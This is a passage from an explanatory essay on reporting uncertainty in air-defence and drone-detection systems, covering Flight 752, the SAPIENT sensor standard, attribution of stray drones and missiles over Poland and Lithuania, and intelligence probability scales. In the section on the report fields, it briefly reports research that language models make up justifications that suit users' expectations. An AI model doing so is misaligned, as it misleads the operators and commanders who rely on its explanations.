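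Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all tracks. If one object in 10,000 is a drone, a 5% miss rate allows about 500 wrong sets in every 10,000, so the sets for every drone could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class. If they calculate the cut-off for "drone" from labelled drones alone, the set will include "drone" for at least 95% of real drones, however rare drones are, as long as new drones resemble the labelled ones.

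That is the same as setting an alarm threshold for a 95% hit rate, with the same drawback. If the classifier separates drones from other objects as well as the radar in the earlier example, about 100 harmless tracks a day will also have "drone" in their sets. Fewer than 1% of the tracks whose sets include "drone" will be drones. An operator who reads "drone or bird, 95%" as a 95% chance of danger, or even a 50% chance of a drone, is making the base-rate mistake again.

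If the classifier has no class for balloons, no set it produces for a balloon can contain the right answer. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), a paper on predicting how busy controllers are, notes that the sets grow when the input is unfamiliar or the model is uncertain. Engineers could therefore watch whether sets become larger than they were when the cut-off was chosen, which may be a warning sign. This check would miss a balloon if the network were overconfident, because a balloon that scores 0.99 for "bird" gets a set with only "bird" in it. To find such errors, someone has to keep checking what a random sample of objects really were, including some that the system confidently labelled as birds.

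## What the report should contain

Along with a well-calibrated probability, a report should tell decision-makers which sensors produced it, whether those sensors were working properly, and what could still change the estimate. Omitting this information can be fatal even when a radar has detected a real object, as happened near Tehran in 2020.

### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US positions in Iraq and expected a counterstrike. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had air-defence units on high alert near Tehran's international airport, which stayed open. One unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

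Iran's investigators traced the disaster to the crew's failure to realign the mobile launcher's radar after moving the unit, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, puts the error at 107 degrees, which would shift an object 10 kilometres away by about 16 kilometres on the screen. The airliner was coming from the airport, to the south-east. A Canadian government team calculated in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) that it would have seemed on the operator's radar to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

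The operator classed the object as a threat and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. WGBH reports that the military had cleared the flight before take-off. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian finding that the operator fired without an answer, although the rules forbade firing without contact and an order. *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of the Canadian report, adds that the call was meant to verify the target as well as obtain approval.

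The Canadian team thought the misalignment and mistaken identification were likely, and knew of nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. It could not confirm that communications had failed, and noted that an outage should have affected other missile units too. It also rejected one operator's errors as the explanation for the disaster, because the unit had been in place for six hours without anyone correcting the alignment, and misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. Another chapter, *Command and Control Failures*, notes that a military centre had civilian radar data and flight information for flight 752, but that Iran never explained how the missile unit was connected to the chain that should have passed this information on.

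Both governments had a stake in the outcome, since Iran had fired the missiles and Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was seeking reparations from Iran. But they agree that the radar was probably misaligned, that the operator mistook an airliner for an attacker, and that nobody who knew about the flight corrected him in time.

### Ten fields

A report on an ambiguous object should have ten fields. Software can fill in most of them, so the operator doesn't have to write those.

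The report should start with what the sensors measured, separate from any interpretation. If an object reported as a "drone" turns out to be a goose, the report was wrong, but "radar echo moving at 25 metres a second" would still be true. Later readers can also reinterpret the measurement. In 1941, Lieutenant Tyler might have doubted his explanation for the Opana echo if the operators had told him its size.

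The next two fields are the probability that an object exists and the probability of each kind of object. Software often merges them. Many camera systems use YOLO, a family of image detectors that can calculate a confidence score by multiplying an object score by the highest class probability. A score of 0.5 could then mean that there is definitely an object, which is equally likely to be a bird or a drone. It could also mean that there is an even chance of the detection being a lens reflection, but that if the object is real, it is certainly a drone. In the first case, the operator needs to look more closely at the object. In the second, the operator needs to check that it exists. The list of kinds must include "none of these", because otherwise a balloon would raise the probabilities reported for drones and birds.

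Position and speed need error ranges so that people can tell whether two reports concern the same object. If a radar and a camera report positions 300 metres apart, and each could be wrong by 500 metres, they may well be following one drone. If each is accurate to 20 metres, there are probably two objects. But an error range normally describes only how much the measurements vary. The radar near Tehran could have given bearings that agreed to within a degree but were all 107 degrees off.

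The report should also list which sensors detected the object and which should have detected it but did not. In the earlier example, a contact flagged by both a radar and a thermal camera had a 30% chance of being a drone. Suppose nearby microphones detect 80% of drones and mistake 5% of other objects for drones, and their errors are independent of the other sensors' errors. If the microphones are working and detect nothing, the probability falls to about 8%. If they are switched off, it stays at 30%. A reader who sees only the sensors that responded can't tell which figure to use.

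Naming the sensors also helps prevent readers from counting one source several times. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that a single sensor can flood a military data stream, so that both people and computers give it too much weight. In an extreme case in 1983, a single satellite reported all five missile launches that appeared on Stanislav Petrov's screen.

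Sensor health covers faults, blocked views, weather and the time of the last alignment check. Alignment can be easy to check near an airport. Four other airliners had taken off shortly before flight 752, and comparing the unit's track of any one of them with that plane's known route should have exposed the 107-degree alignment error.

A separate field should mark the data as live or test. In November 1979, NORAD staff saw a test scenario that looked like a mass attack, and nothing on their screens marked it as a test.

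The report should name each harmless explanation and mark it as ruled out, still open or not yet checked. For the Tehran operator, "Civilian departure: not checked" would have been an accurate and worrying entry. If a language model drafts this field, each entry should link to the record behind it, such as a flight plan. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models make up justifications that suit the user's expectations, and that such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

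The second-to-last field states which observation would resolve the ambiguity and how soon somebody can make it, which gives a commander an option besides firing on the object or dismissing it. The officers who tracked Mathias Rust across the Soviet Union in 1987 dismissed his plane, and a pending request for another visual check might have kept the question open as he passed from one command to the next. The last field gives the time of the next update. Without it, a reader who has heard nothing for five minutes can't tell whether nothing has changed or the line has failed, and may keep using an estimate that the sender has already dropped.

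### SAPIENT, a British standard for sensor messages

Britain's Ministry of Defence developed SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), a common message format that lets sensors from different makers work together. Each sensor analyses its own data, often with AI, and sends short messages to a fusion module, which merges them, raises alerts and can direct sensors to look again. The ministry has adopted SAPIENT for counter-drone systems, and NATO is making it the basis of a recommended standard, according to *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. BSI, the British standards body, publishes the specification as BSI Flex 335. The second version sets requirements for the links between sensors, fusion software and "effectors", which include jammers and weapons (BSI, 2024).

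The format has room for most of the uncertainty discussed above, but makes little of it compulsory. Marshall, Faulkner and Mann (2023), in *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, set out the version that preceded the British standard. A detection message must give the time, the sensor, an identifier for the object and a position. It may also include:

- a detection confidence, defined as the probability from 0 to 1 that the sensor has detected a real object
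- a list of possible kinds of object, with or without a probability for each
- error ranges for position and velocity
- links to images, and to the separate detections that went into a merged one.

When a sensor joins the network, it declares whether it will give a probability for every kind of object or only for the most likely one. With the second option, the fusion module might receive "drone, 0.55" but not the 0.40 score for "bird". The document's sample message gives a detection confidence of 0.99 and classifies the object as an air vehicle with a confidence of 1. It gives no error range for the position.

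Marshall and colleagues reserve the class "Unknown" for "I am certain this is an unknown class", as opposed to "I can't tell". This distinction is useful because a sensor that can't distinguish a drone from a bird should divide its probability between them, but it depends on every manufacturer following the rule. The basic list of classes puts birds under animals and drones under air vehicles. It has no entry for balloons, although users can extend it.

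SAPIENT covers sensor health best. Sensors should report their status at least once a minute, including faults, tampering, bad weather and areas they cannot see. They can also report their current detection and false-alarm rates. The fusion module can direct a steerable sensor to look at a particular spot, and the sensor replies with a detection or "Nothing found". Software could use these messages to work out which sensors had a clear view of an object but failed to detect it.

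The 2023 version has no field that marks a detection as live or test. It also has no field for explanations that are still open or for the observation that would decide between them, so these would have to go into the free text of an alert. The alert message, which is meant for the operator, has an optional confidence value from 0 to 1, but Marshall and colleagues do not define it. The value could be the probability that the object exists, that the object is a drone, or that the alert deserves attention. William Odom faced the same ambiguity in 1979, when NORAD repeated that it had "high confidence".

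Other formats are more explicit about what a probability is based on. Open Simulation Interface's *osi_featuredata.proto*, a format for simulated sensors, defines the existence probability of a radar detection as independent of any past experience with similar detections. Users therefore know that the number is based on the current measurement and that they must still combine it with a base rate.

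Even when a sensing system transmits its probabilities, the operator's screen may not show them. According to projectqai's documentation, its Hydris software, which can receive SAPIENT messages, displays the classification as a symbol and a label and uses the confidence for filtering. If the screen shows nothing else, an object that barely passed the filter looks the same as one classified with near certainty.

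### Turning a probability into an identity label

Military screens usually mark each track with an identity. The US standard for map symbols, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *MIL-STD-2525D*, defines the terms, and Carmenta's *MIL-STD-2525C Appendix E SIDC identifiers* lists the codes from an earlier edition, including a separate set for exercises. In rough terms, the labels mean:

| Label | Meaning | Exercise version |
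|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet | Exercise pending |
| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated it but could not identify it | Exercise unknown |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly | Exercise assumed friend |
| Friend | Friendly | Exercise friend |
| Neutral | On neither side | Exercise neutral |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile | Joker |
| Hostile | Judged to be an enemy or a threat | Faker |

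The exercise versions of the labels, such as "faker" for a friendly aircraft playing the enemy, are a good way to handle test data, and SAPIENT could adopt them. The labels are also quick to read, and commanders can base rules for the use of weapons on them.

But an operator who knows only that a track is "suspect" has no starting figure to update when a pilot reports back. The operator also can't use that one label to decide both whether to send a jet and whether to fire. Under the earlier assumptions, sending a jet was worthwhile above a probability of 4.8% and firing above 71%, and "suspect" could describe a track below, between or above those thresholds.

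The labels also describe which side a radar contact is on, but the first thing to establish about an ambiguous contact is what it is. Calling a flock of birds friendly, neutral or hostile is not useful. A Ukrainian drone that has strayed into Lithuania carrying explosives belongs to a friendly country but is still dangerous. "Hostile" combines the kind of object, its purpose and its owner, and the evidence about its owner needs separate treatment.

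Labels tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone, as the "friendly" mark on Rust's plane did in 1987. It makes sense to keep the labels but to attach to each one its probability, the time it was assigned and the name of whoever assigned it.

### The same contact, reported twice

The contact with a 30% chance of being a drone could easily reach a commander as:

> Hostile drone, high confidence.

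Each part of this message is understandable. Both sensors had raised a drone alarm, both signals were strong, and the object was heading for a city. But the object is probably not a drone, no sensor has measured hostility, and signal strength is not the same as the probability of a drone. A commander who believed the message would think the 71% threshold had been passed and might fire over the city.

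A better first line would be:

> Unidentified object 11 km east of the city, heading west. Drone 30%, birds 55%. Jet can identify it by 02:21. Next update 02:14.

The full report behind that line might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured | Radar echo for 90 seconds; warm spot on thermal camera |
| Object exists | 97% |
| Kind | Drone 30%, birds 55%, balloon 3%, none of these 9%, no object 3%; assumes that 1 track in 10,000 is a drone |
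| Position and speed | 11 km east of the city, ± 200 m; 25 m/s, ± 3 m/s |
| Sensors | Detected by radar and thermal camera; microphones in range but switched off |
| Sensor health | Radar alignment checked against an airliner at 01:50; camera view clear |
| Live or test | Live |
| Harmless explanations | Birds: open, migration under way. Weather balloon: not checked. Airliner: ruled out |
| Would settle it | Identification by a fighter pilot, possible by 02:21 |
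| Next update | 02:14, or at once if the object turns or descends |

The report should state the assumed base rate because the result depends heavily on it. A commander who knows that war has come closer to the border can then ask for a new figure.

Probasco and colleagues suggest another way to show where a number comes from. They contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The equivalent here would be a statement that about 30% of tracks flagged by both sensors have turned out to be drones. This wording would be better if the command had kept records of how those tracks turned out, but misleading if somebody had calculated the 30% from assumed error rates.

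### Operators with only seconds to read

An operator with a fast object on the screen does not have time to read ten fields. The British government's page on SAPIENT lists a need for rapid response that "precludes manual analysis" among the problems the system addresses. Adding fields could even do harm if the operator spends the available time looking for the one that matters.

The usual reply is to show one line and keep the rest available on request. Mark Bailey, a US Army Reserve officer who writes about AI and intelligence, proposes something similar in HSToday's *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations*. He argues that operators, engineers and oversight officials need different amounts of detail, but that all of it should lead back to the same evidence, which investigators should be able to replay later. This would have been enough in many of the historical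 cases. Lithuanian officials had about twenty minutes on 15 September 2026, and a commander can read the table above in well under a minute.

However, detail on request helps only people who know what to request. The operator near Tehran presumably did not suspect the radar's alignment, and would have had no reason to open a page about it. The software should move a field into the top line whenever its value could change the decision. In the sample, the microphones can stay in the table because, even if they were on and silent, the probability would drop to 8%, which still justifies sending the jet but not firing. "Radar alignment not checked", "test data" and "civilian flights not checked" would all have to go at the top. The rule has to be strict, because operators will soon stop reading a top line that always carries three warnings.

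For weapons that must fire within seconds of detection, even a one-line report may take too long to read, so commanders have to make most of the decision beforehand. Iran says it had done this with a rule that a unit must not fire without contact with command and an order, but the operator fired anyway. A lock on the launcher could have enforced the rule. But an attacker could then disarm the unit by jamming its radio, so whoever installs such a lock has to decide whether that risk is worse than the risk to nearby airliners.

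## Reporting who sent the object and why

The ten fields leave out who launched the object because that evidence can take much longer to gather. A radar can measure an object's course within seconds, but investigators may need days to work out who launched it, and they may never learn why. Attribution therefore needs a separate estimate, with its own evidence and update time.

Estimating who sent an object and why takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Investigators can identify a missile's type without knowing which army fired it, since Russia and Ukraine both use weapons of Soviet design. If they establish that Russian soldiers fired it, they still have to ask whether anyone meant it to land where it did, because missiles can miss their targets and jamming can send a drone across a border.

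### Kinds of evidence and when they arrive

| Evidence | Usually arrives after | Can establish | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Seconds to minutes | Route since first detection, sometimes the launch area | Who launched it |
| Radio signals | Seconds to hours | That somebody is controlling it, and roughly from where | Whom the controller works for |
| Wreckage | Hours to weeks | Type, factory, explosives, sometimes the programmed route | Who launched a type that several armies use |
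| Intelligence | Hours to weeks | Orders, preparations, the unit that fired | Often hard for outsiders to check |
| Admission | Hours, or never | The launcher, and the launcher's account of the purpose | Whether the account is true |

How well a track shows where an object was launched depends on the object. After a ballistic missile's engine burns out, gravity and air resistance determine its path, so software can trace that path back to an approximate launch area. A drone or cruise missile can turn at any point, and radar may first detect it far from its launch site. On 16 August 2026, a Spanish fighter shot down a drone over Romania. The drone had entered from Moldova, but that did not mean Moldova was likely to be responsible.

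Radio signals can help identify the sender if an operator is steering the drone, because receivers in two places can locate the transmitter. But the transmitter may be only a relay, and a drone that follows a stored route may emit nothing.

Wreckage best identifies the sender when only one side uses the weapon. Three objects fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026, and specialists identified all of them from debris as Kh-101 cruise missiles, which Russian bombers launch and Ukraine does not have. Prosecutors preliminarily found that a plant in Dubna, near Moscow, had made them in the last quarter of 2026, according to Meduza's *All three 'flying objects' that fell in Poland* (2026). This evidence leaves little doubt that Russia launched them. Debris from an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile, is much weaker evidence because both armies fire it. If a drone's memory survives,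 it may contain the programmed route, which is about the best physical evidence of intent.

### Przewodów, November 2022

At about 15:40 on 15 November 2022, a missile hit a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine, and killed two men. Russia fired about ninety missiles at Ukraine that day, so a Russian missile was the obvious explanation. That evening the Associated Press, relying on one anonymous US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a Russian attack on collective security, and Latvia's defence minister also blamed Russia.

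The Polish government raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when it feels threatened. Around midnight the foreign ministry announced that a "Russian-made" missile had fallen on Poland, and summoned the Russian ambassador. "Russian-made" described where the missile was manufactured, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Russia had fired it. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, was more careful and said there was no conclusive evidence of who had launched it. A few hours later President Biden, at a summit in Bali, said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely.

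By the afternoon of 16 November, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had both said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray and that nothing pointed to a deliberate attack. Poland did not invoke Article 4. The Associated Press withdrew its report and fired a reporter. Zelensky first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then conceded that nobody knew for sure. In September 2023 the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish investigators had identified a Ukrainian S-300, and that Russian launchers had been too far away to reach the village with such a missile.

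The Polish foreign ministry correctly identified the missile's design, but some people then wrongly named Russia as the launcher. Tracking data later showed their mistake. News reports said that a NATO aircraft had followed the missile in flight, so the data existed that afternoon, but the public heard nothing about a trajectory for about eleven hours. The Polish government used that time fairly well by raising military readiness, a step that it could reverse and that made sense whoever had fired the missile.

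Stoltenberg also said that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian attack. That is a defensible view of who was to blame, but a report should not enter it in the field that records who fired.

### Stray Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian weapons have continued to land in NATO countries. Sytas and Laizans report that NATO jets shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia in May 2026 and over Latvia in June and August. If Kyiv is right that Russian jamming steered them there, Russia caused the incursions even though Ukraine launched the drones. If the report had only one field for "responsible state", the system could not record both countries' roles.

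Assumptions about who owns an object can also distort judgments of how dangerous it is. At 05:47 on Sunday 18 October 2026, Lithuanian radar detected an object over Poland, 30 to 40 kilometres from the Lithuanian border. It crossed the border at 06:02. Residents of Kalvarija began calling emergency services about the sound of a drone, but officials did not decide to send up jets until 06:40. The object exploded in the Pasvalys district, in northern Lithuania.

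The prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, said the next day that the object was a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives. Ukrainian representatives had confirmed losing contact with a drone during an attack that Sunday and thought it might be the same one. Sinkevičius said Lithuania uses a different alert procedure for objects from friendly countries: "we do not automatically react to it as a threat" (translated from nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu*, 2026).

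Officials had inferred the drone's owner from the direction it came from, and the danger from the presumed owner. The drone did belong to a friendly country, but it was armed. Its speed gave them another reason to hesitate, because an object that covers 30 to 40 kilometres in 15 minutes could also be a light aircraft. Giedrius Premeneckas, the chief of the defence staff, said that light aircraft quite often fly there without a flight plan or radio contact. But an object from Belarus could equally be a light aircraft, and the procedure for it would have been different. A report should state "launcher: probably friendly" and "explosives: unknown" on separate lines, so that readers don't assume an object is unarmed because its launcher is probably friendly.

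### Official wording in Romania and Lithuania

After the August shoot-down, Romania's defence ministry gave only the drone's route, saying that radar had detected it entering from Moldova, 24 kilometres north of Galați. Colonel Martin O'Donnell, a NATO spokesman, said that details were still under investigation but that the drone appeared to be Russian, according to BlackSeaNews' *У НАТО заявили, що дрон, збитий в Румунії, ймовірно належав Росії*. Both statements were sound, and O'Donnell marked his as a judgement. However, "Russian" was ambiguous because it could refer to the drone's factory, its launch crew or its purpose.

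Lithuanian officials were slower to name a country after the shoot-down of 15 September. Lrytas reported that the defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, at first described only an object that had entered from Belarus. Later that day his Italian counterpart, Guido Crosetto, said that it had "most probably" come from Russia. Kaunas told reporters that the debris would show whether the drone was Russian and "possibly a provocation", or another country's. He was treating origin and intent as one question, although a Russian drone that had lost its way would leave the same debris as one sent to provoke.

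On the first day, Eduardas Silva, who makes the Lithuanian programme *Poligonas*, inferred that the drone was probably Russian-made because the wreckage contained a lot of black foam, whereas the Fire Point drones that attack Russia are mostly carbon fibre. He also thought the flight looked like a deliberate test, according to Lrytas' *NATO naikintuvams numušus droną* (2026). A Ukrainian military source who had looked at photographs agreed that the debris might be Russian, Klaipėdos diena's *Ukrainos šaltinis* (2026) reports. The officials' findings supported Silva's view of the drone's make but not of its purpose. The foam gave him evidence of how the drone was built, but he had no comparable evidence that the flight was a test.

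On 16 September President Gitanas Nausėda identified the drone as a Gerbera, a Russian type. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that he relied on preliminary information to explain how a drone meant to attack Ukraine entered Lithuanian airspace. Specialists were still analysing its electronics. Радио Свобода's *Сбитый над Литвой беспилотник принадлежит России* ("The drone shot down over Lithuania belongs to Russia") reports that he said "most likely" twice, once about the drone's origin and intended target and once about the absence of a deliberate act against Lithuania, but the article's title omits this qualification.

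Kaunas did not confirm that the drone was Russian until 17 September, and explained that he had wanted exact data from Lithuanian intelligence, according to Kauno diena's *Robertas Kaunas* (2026). By then Lithuania had delivered a protest note to Belarus, which it could justify from the drone's route alone. Some politicians doubted the finding about intent and asked whether the flight had been a provocation, as Jačauskas reports in *Politikai kelia klausimų, ar „Gerbera“ tikrai nebuvo rusų provokacija*. They had some reason to ask, because the president did not say whether he was relying on jamming records or the drone's memory, either of which could support his account.

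### Poland, November 2026

Poland faced the question of intent twice within four days. After the missiles of 20 November, the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, announced that two missiles and a jet-powered drone had come down, according to NV's *Russian Kh-101 missile and jet drone land in eastern Poland* (2026). The original count may have included a qualification that later reports dropped, because *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) gives it as two missiles and "probably a drone". Two days later prosecutors said all three were missiles. Poland had misidentified the type of one object but was right about who launched them, the reverse of what happened after Przewodów.

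Better identification of the objects did not settle their purpose. In *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland*, DeCamp (2026) reports that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk accused Russia of an "intentional provocation", while President Trump said the objects had landed "by mistake". Neither view depended on whether the third object was a drone.

An improbably high number of missiles crossing a border does not prove that they were sent there deliberately. Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia fired 72 Kh-101s that night. Polish forces tracked 11 objects, three of which crossed the border, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Poland discloses why it didn't shoot down Russian cruise missile*. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile had a 1% chance of straying into Poland, independently of the others. Three or more of the 72 would then stray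 only about 4% of the time. The 4% is the chance of so many strays if all were accidents, not the chance that all were accidents. Accidental strays also might not be independent, because jamming in one area, or one wrong entry copied into several flight plans, could divert a group of missiles together.

NV's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026) reports that a jet-powered drone crossed into Poland near the village of Dorohusk late on 23 November, during another Russian attack on western Ukraine. Radar tracked it throughout, and commanders had authority to shoot it down. It then turned east, and they held fire because shooting it down might cause damage on the ground.

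The commanders did not need to know who had sent the drone or why. The drone's turn reduced the harm they could expect from letting it go, while the danger from debris stayed much the same. Under the cost rule, the probability needed to justify firing therefore rose, even though the drone was just as likely to be Russian as before.

The next day Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, said Poland assumed the flight was deliberate because a coincidence was hard to imagine. He also said Poland did not know whether the drone was armed or a decoy, according to РБК-Україна's *Дрон РФ залетів у Польщу*. Unnamed sources close to his ministry called it a reconnaissance drone with cameras, but Zalewski regarded drones of this type as strike drones, which can use their cameras to navigate.

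YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026) reports his remark alongside a meeting that afternoon, which NATO ambassadors held to discuss the missiles. The timing is weak evidence that the crossing was deliberate, because Russia was also attacking targets close to the border that night, which made an accident more likely than usual. The drone's turn is ambiguous too. It may have completed a reconnaissance flight or recovered from jamming, or its planners may have routed it through Poland to reach a Ukrainian target from an unexpected side. In the last case, Russia would have violated the border on purpose without intending anything against Poland, so the choice between "deliberate" and "accidental" is too coarse.

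### What cyber investigators separate

Investigators of cyber attacks have worked through similar steps for decades. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, distinguished three possible answers to the question of who was behind an attack: the machine it came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. Tracing an attack to a server in one country proves little about who was responsible if the attacker hijacked the server. For a drone, the three equivalents are the aircraft and its launch site, the crew, and whoever gave the order.

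Attackers also plant evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces of code linked to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of the most convincing traces was forged, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. A victim who correctly traced one of Turla's attacks to an Iranian group's server could still have blamed the wrong country.

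Faking a drone flight is harder than copying code, but an army can relaunch captured drones or build imitations. In August 2026, Lithuania's prime minister did not rule out that a drone shot down over Latvia was part of a false-flag operation, according to a headline on BlackSeaNews. A report should therefore list planted evidence among the possible explanations and give it a probability, usually a low one. As with sensors, the system should look for agreement between sources that one person could not easily have tampered with together. A logo adds little to a serial number on the same wing, but a satellite's detection of the launch counts as a second piece of evidence.

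### Naming a culprit early or waiting

Supporters of early public attribution argue that a state has less to gain from sending drones it can disown if it expects to be exposed within hours. Residents who spent part of the night in a shelter also want to know whether their country is under attack. If the government stays silent, others will answer that question instead, as an Italian minister and a television presenter did in Lithuania. Early attribution can also bring practical help. Within days of the missiles falling in Poland, NATO had met and its commander had sent an early-warning aircraft.

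Those who prefer to wait can point to Przewodów. If NATO governments had treated the first report as established, they would have debated how to respond to a Russian strike on a member state that had not happened. The accused government can also cite a withdrawn accusation to discredit later ones that are true. Accusations are also less of a deterrent if allies do not believe them, and in November 2026 the Kremlin could see that Warsaw and Washington disagreed about Russia's intentions.

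There is a strong case for quickly reporting the object's route and type, and also its launcher when only one state uses the weapon. The case is weak for intent, because the evidence comes last and a mistake is most dangerous. Waiting to name the launcher also does less harm than it seems, because governments can raise readiness, close airspace or protest about a route before they know whose drone it was. In the Kaunas case, the wait lasted more than two days with no obvious harm to Lithuania, although such a delay would have been much harder to sustain in a larger attack.

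### A rule for wording

A report should state the strongest claim that the evidence supports, name that evidence, and then list competing explanations for what remains uncertain, with a probability for each. It should never describe an object only as "Russian", because that could mean "Russian-made", "launched by Russia" or "sent into Lithuania on purpose". Developers should take the same care when naming a classifier's classes. If a class is called "Russian drone", the software will seem to have identified who launched the object every time it recognises a shape. "Gerbera type" is a better label because a camera can establish it.

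An invented example shows how the estimate should change. A drone enters from Belarus and jets shoot it down. Investigators then identify it as a type that is 20 times as likely to turn up if Russia launched the drone as under either of the other explanations. Later they decode a flight plan with a target in Ukraine. They judge this plan only ten times as likely if a Russian drone went off course as if Russia sent it in on purpose, because planners could have loaded a false route. The plan practically rules out the two explanations in which Russia did not launch the drone.

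| Explanation | Track only | After wreckage | After flight plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drone, off course | 45% | 79% | 98% |
| Russian drone, sent on purpose | 10% | 17% | 2% |
| Ukrainian drone, off course | 35% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Something else | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

The wreckage raises the probability of a Russian launch from 55% to 96% but leaves the odds of accident to purpose unchanged at 4.5 to 1. A minister who hears only that the drone "is now confirmed as Russian" may think the case for a provocation is much stronger, although only the flight plan is evidence about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

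The wording could then change as follows:

After 20 minutes, the system reports that the drone entered from Belarus. It has not established who launched the drone, and gives a 55% chance that it was Russia, 35% that it was Ukraine and 10% that it was someone else. The first findings from the wreckage are due at noon. After the wreckage is examined, the system reports that Russia uses this type of drone and that there is a 96% chance Russia launched it. The purpose is not established, with a 79% chance that the drone went off course and a 17% chance that it was sent on purpose. The drone's flight memory is still being analyzed.

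The figures in the first column are guesses, because there are too few solved cases to calculate them from, and a minister could choose numbers that suit a policy already decided. Analysts can give ranges, and can have two teams estimate separately before either hears the minister's view. They can also keep the first estimate on file with the final finding, so that after some years somebody can check the analysts' calibration as engineers check a classifier's.

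## Expressing uncertainty in words, numbers and displays

Most intelligence agencies express probability in words, so analysts who use percentages to estimate who launched a drone depart from custom. A writer and a reader can take the same phrase to mean very different odds.

In 1951, Sherman Kent, a senior official at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), discovered that people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds it expresses. His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he meant. Kent said 65:35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with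 him, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five terms to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, for example, and "probable" about 75%. They had first tried eleven terms, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Under that rule, "possible drone" is the wrong phrase for a track with an estimated 30% chance of being a drone.

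Some of Kent's colleagues thought his definitions gave language a false precision, and pointed out that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway. Kent conceded the second point and stopped trying to get the table into every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from the period, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called its chances "fair". In 1977, General David Gray still regretted not insisting on a figure, according to a history cited in Friedman's *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

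### Official scales

American and British intelligence agencies now have fixed scales for expressing uncertainty. The American scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*.

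| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
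| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges. They matter little to a person who rounds to the nearest 5%, but software that calculated 22% would have no term for it. Neither scale fits the decisions in the earlier example, where sending a jet was worthwhile above 4.8% and firing above 71%. A commander who reads "likely" can't tell whether the probability is above 71%. "Almost no chance" sounds like a reason to do nothing, but it can mean 4.9%, which would justify sending a jet. An alarm from the radar alone, at 0.94%, is below the lowest range on the American scale.

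Readers often don't follow a scale even when they have it in front of them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey in which people read eight sentences from a United Nations climate panel report and could consult the panel's conversion table, which defines "very likely" as above 90%. Only 27% of the British readers' best estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell within the official ranges. The researchers also built a scale from American readers' answers. This scale defined "very likely" as 75% to 100%, and it matched 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones. Part of that gain comes from its wider ranges at the ends of the scale, which estimates are more likely to fall within.

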